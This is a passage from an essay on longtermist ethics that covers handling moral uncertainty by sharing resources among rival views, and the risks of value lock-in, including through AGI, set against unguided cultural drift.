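Choosing the floor is difficult. Forethought describes a future in which the solar system's resources support a vast number of beings in constant agony. Ten times as many such beings seems many times worse, perhaps ten times. But if the floor is just below the value of the first outcome, the planner would treat the second as barely worse. If she removes the floor but keeps a low ceiling, possible suffering can dominate her decisions. Roughly 10^22 star systems are within reach, so the worst outcome could be more than 10^22 times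 as bad as the best is good. Even a chance of about 1 in 10^22 that someone fills all those systems with suffering would then make human survival bad in expectation, and the planner might have a reason to promote extinction.

The planner could give each rival view some of the resources instead of combining the views into one function. Bostrom has proposed a moral parliament, in which delegates represent moral views in proportion to their credibility and bargain with one another. The simplest version divides all the resources among the views. The table uses the three economists' functions, with their typical lives in Bliss, Striving and the mixture, and gives each result as a percentage of the best possible under each function.

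| How people use the galaxies | If only pleasure counts | If only achievement counts | If both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for Bliss | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All for Striving | 2% | 100% | 33% |
| All for the mixture | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| A third for each | 44% | 53% | 44% |

A planner who maximises the average percentage chooses the mixture, which averages 63%. Equal shares average only 47%, but they protect against a bad result by any one standard, since no view gets less than 44%. With equal shares, the planner also doesn't need to know how to create lives that please everyone.

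Sharing requires some way to decide what counts as a separate view. If three views share the galaxies equally, and hedonists then split into two schools that each count as a view, the hedonists' combined share rises from a third to half. Weighting views by credibility avoids this, but people disagree about credibility too. Forethought thinks groups might in practice divide space roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins.

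Sharing works well for Armstrong's robot when the same option is good for both utility functions. If a square is worth 0.7 on the left function and 0.5 on the right, its expected value is about 0.60, so the robot goes there and raises both. But if another square is worth 1.5 on the left function and −0.1 on the right, its expected value is about 0.70, so the robot goes there instead and leaves the right function lower than if it had done nothing. Armstrong thinks the worst conflicts are between goals such as creating as many happy lives as possible and preventing all suffering. Dividing the galaxies would not satisfy someone who believes her neighbours are using theirs for torture.

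### Permanent values or wandering ones

A division of space could last as long as the stars. Forethought suggests that a group holding a star system could probably defend it against a much stronger attacker, because the distances are enormous, dust clouds offer protection, and the group could threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. The first settlers' values might then govern each system indefinitely.

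AGI could cause lock-in sooner. Forethought cites an argument by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) that an AGI told to enforce a constitution could keep doing so indefinitely. It could store copies of itself in many places and reload the original to check whether its goals had changed. Human rulers, by contrast, die, and their successors reinterpret the rulers' instructions. Forethought considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction.

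Rulers can use their time in power to make themselves safer, so the effects of their rule may never fade. This answers a common objection, which MacAskill discusses in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), that the effects of anything short of extinction will eventually fade. The objection would be right if the risk of being overthrown stayed constant, since a regime with a 10% risk each century has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves every century, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. MacAskill calls this dynamic "lock-in escape velocity" in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025). For example, a dictator might secure ten years in power, use them to secure another twenty, and acquire AGI before those run out.

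None of this shows that lock-in will happen. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill lists several other routes to it, including immortal people and lasting self-modification, but says he is not very confident that they will occur. Karnofsky calls his account of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”*. Perfect copies may also preserve a constitution's words without settling what they mean. If a constitution protects "persons" and minds later learn to merge, an AGI must decide a question that its designers never considered. Reloading the original would restore an earlier interpreter, which would still have no answer from the designers.

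Hanson now considers unguided cultural drift the greater danger. In his account, humanity once consisted of many small societies, and those with harmful customs tended to shrink or copy more successful neighbours. Today's cultures are fewer, more alike and faster to change, and they rarely suffer war, famine or disease because of bad norms. Their norms can therefore drift far from those that keep a society going. Hanson treats low fertility as a major symptom. His objections to drift and to the long reflection seem to have the same basis, which is that in both cases competition no longer corrects a society's mistakes.

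Small random changes add up. Suppose a culture's values move one unit in a random direction along a line each generation. After 100 generations, they will typically be about ten units from where they started. If a corrective force removes a tenth of the distance from the starting point each generation, the typical distance levels off at about 2.3 units.

But natural selection corrects cultures towards whatever survives and spreads, which may not be good. It can favor a conquering empire over a gentle society that the empire destroys. Low fertility is also ambiguous evidence, because it partly reflects people's own choices and the survival of more children. If values change because people hear better arguments, or because a group such as slaves gains a voice, a force that reverses the change would do harm.

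Supporters of Hanson's view can answer that someone whose values had drifted badly would see the drift as progress. This is a real difficulty, but it applies equally to the values a planner might lock in to prevent drift, because those values also came from earlier drift.

Later generations can correct drift if they notice it and still have the power to act, but lock-in is by definition almost impossible to undo, which is a good reason to fear it more. The two dangers can also occur together, because the first generation with the technology for lock-in may make its own drifted values permanent. Delaying lock-in therefore helps if people use the time to think and argue freely, but it hurts if their values mostly drift.

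Forethought's proposals for delaying lock-in include a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and laws that expire unless governments renew them. If the parties to a fifty-year treaty can't agree on whether to renew it, the treaty ends, whereas a permanent treaty would stay in force until they agreed to end it. The drawbacks are that good protections can lapse as easily as bad ones, and that every renewal gives powerful groups another chance to rewrite the terms. An expiry date also doesn't restrain a government that becomes strong enough to ignore the treaty before the fifty years are up.
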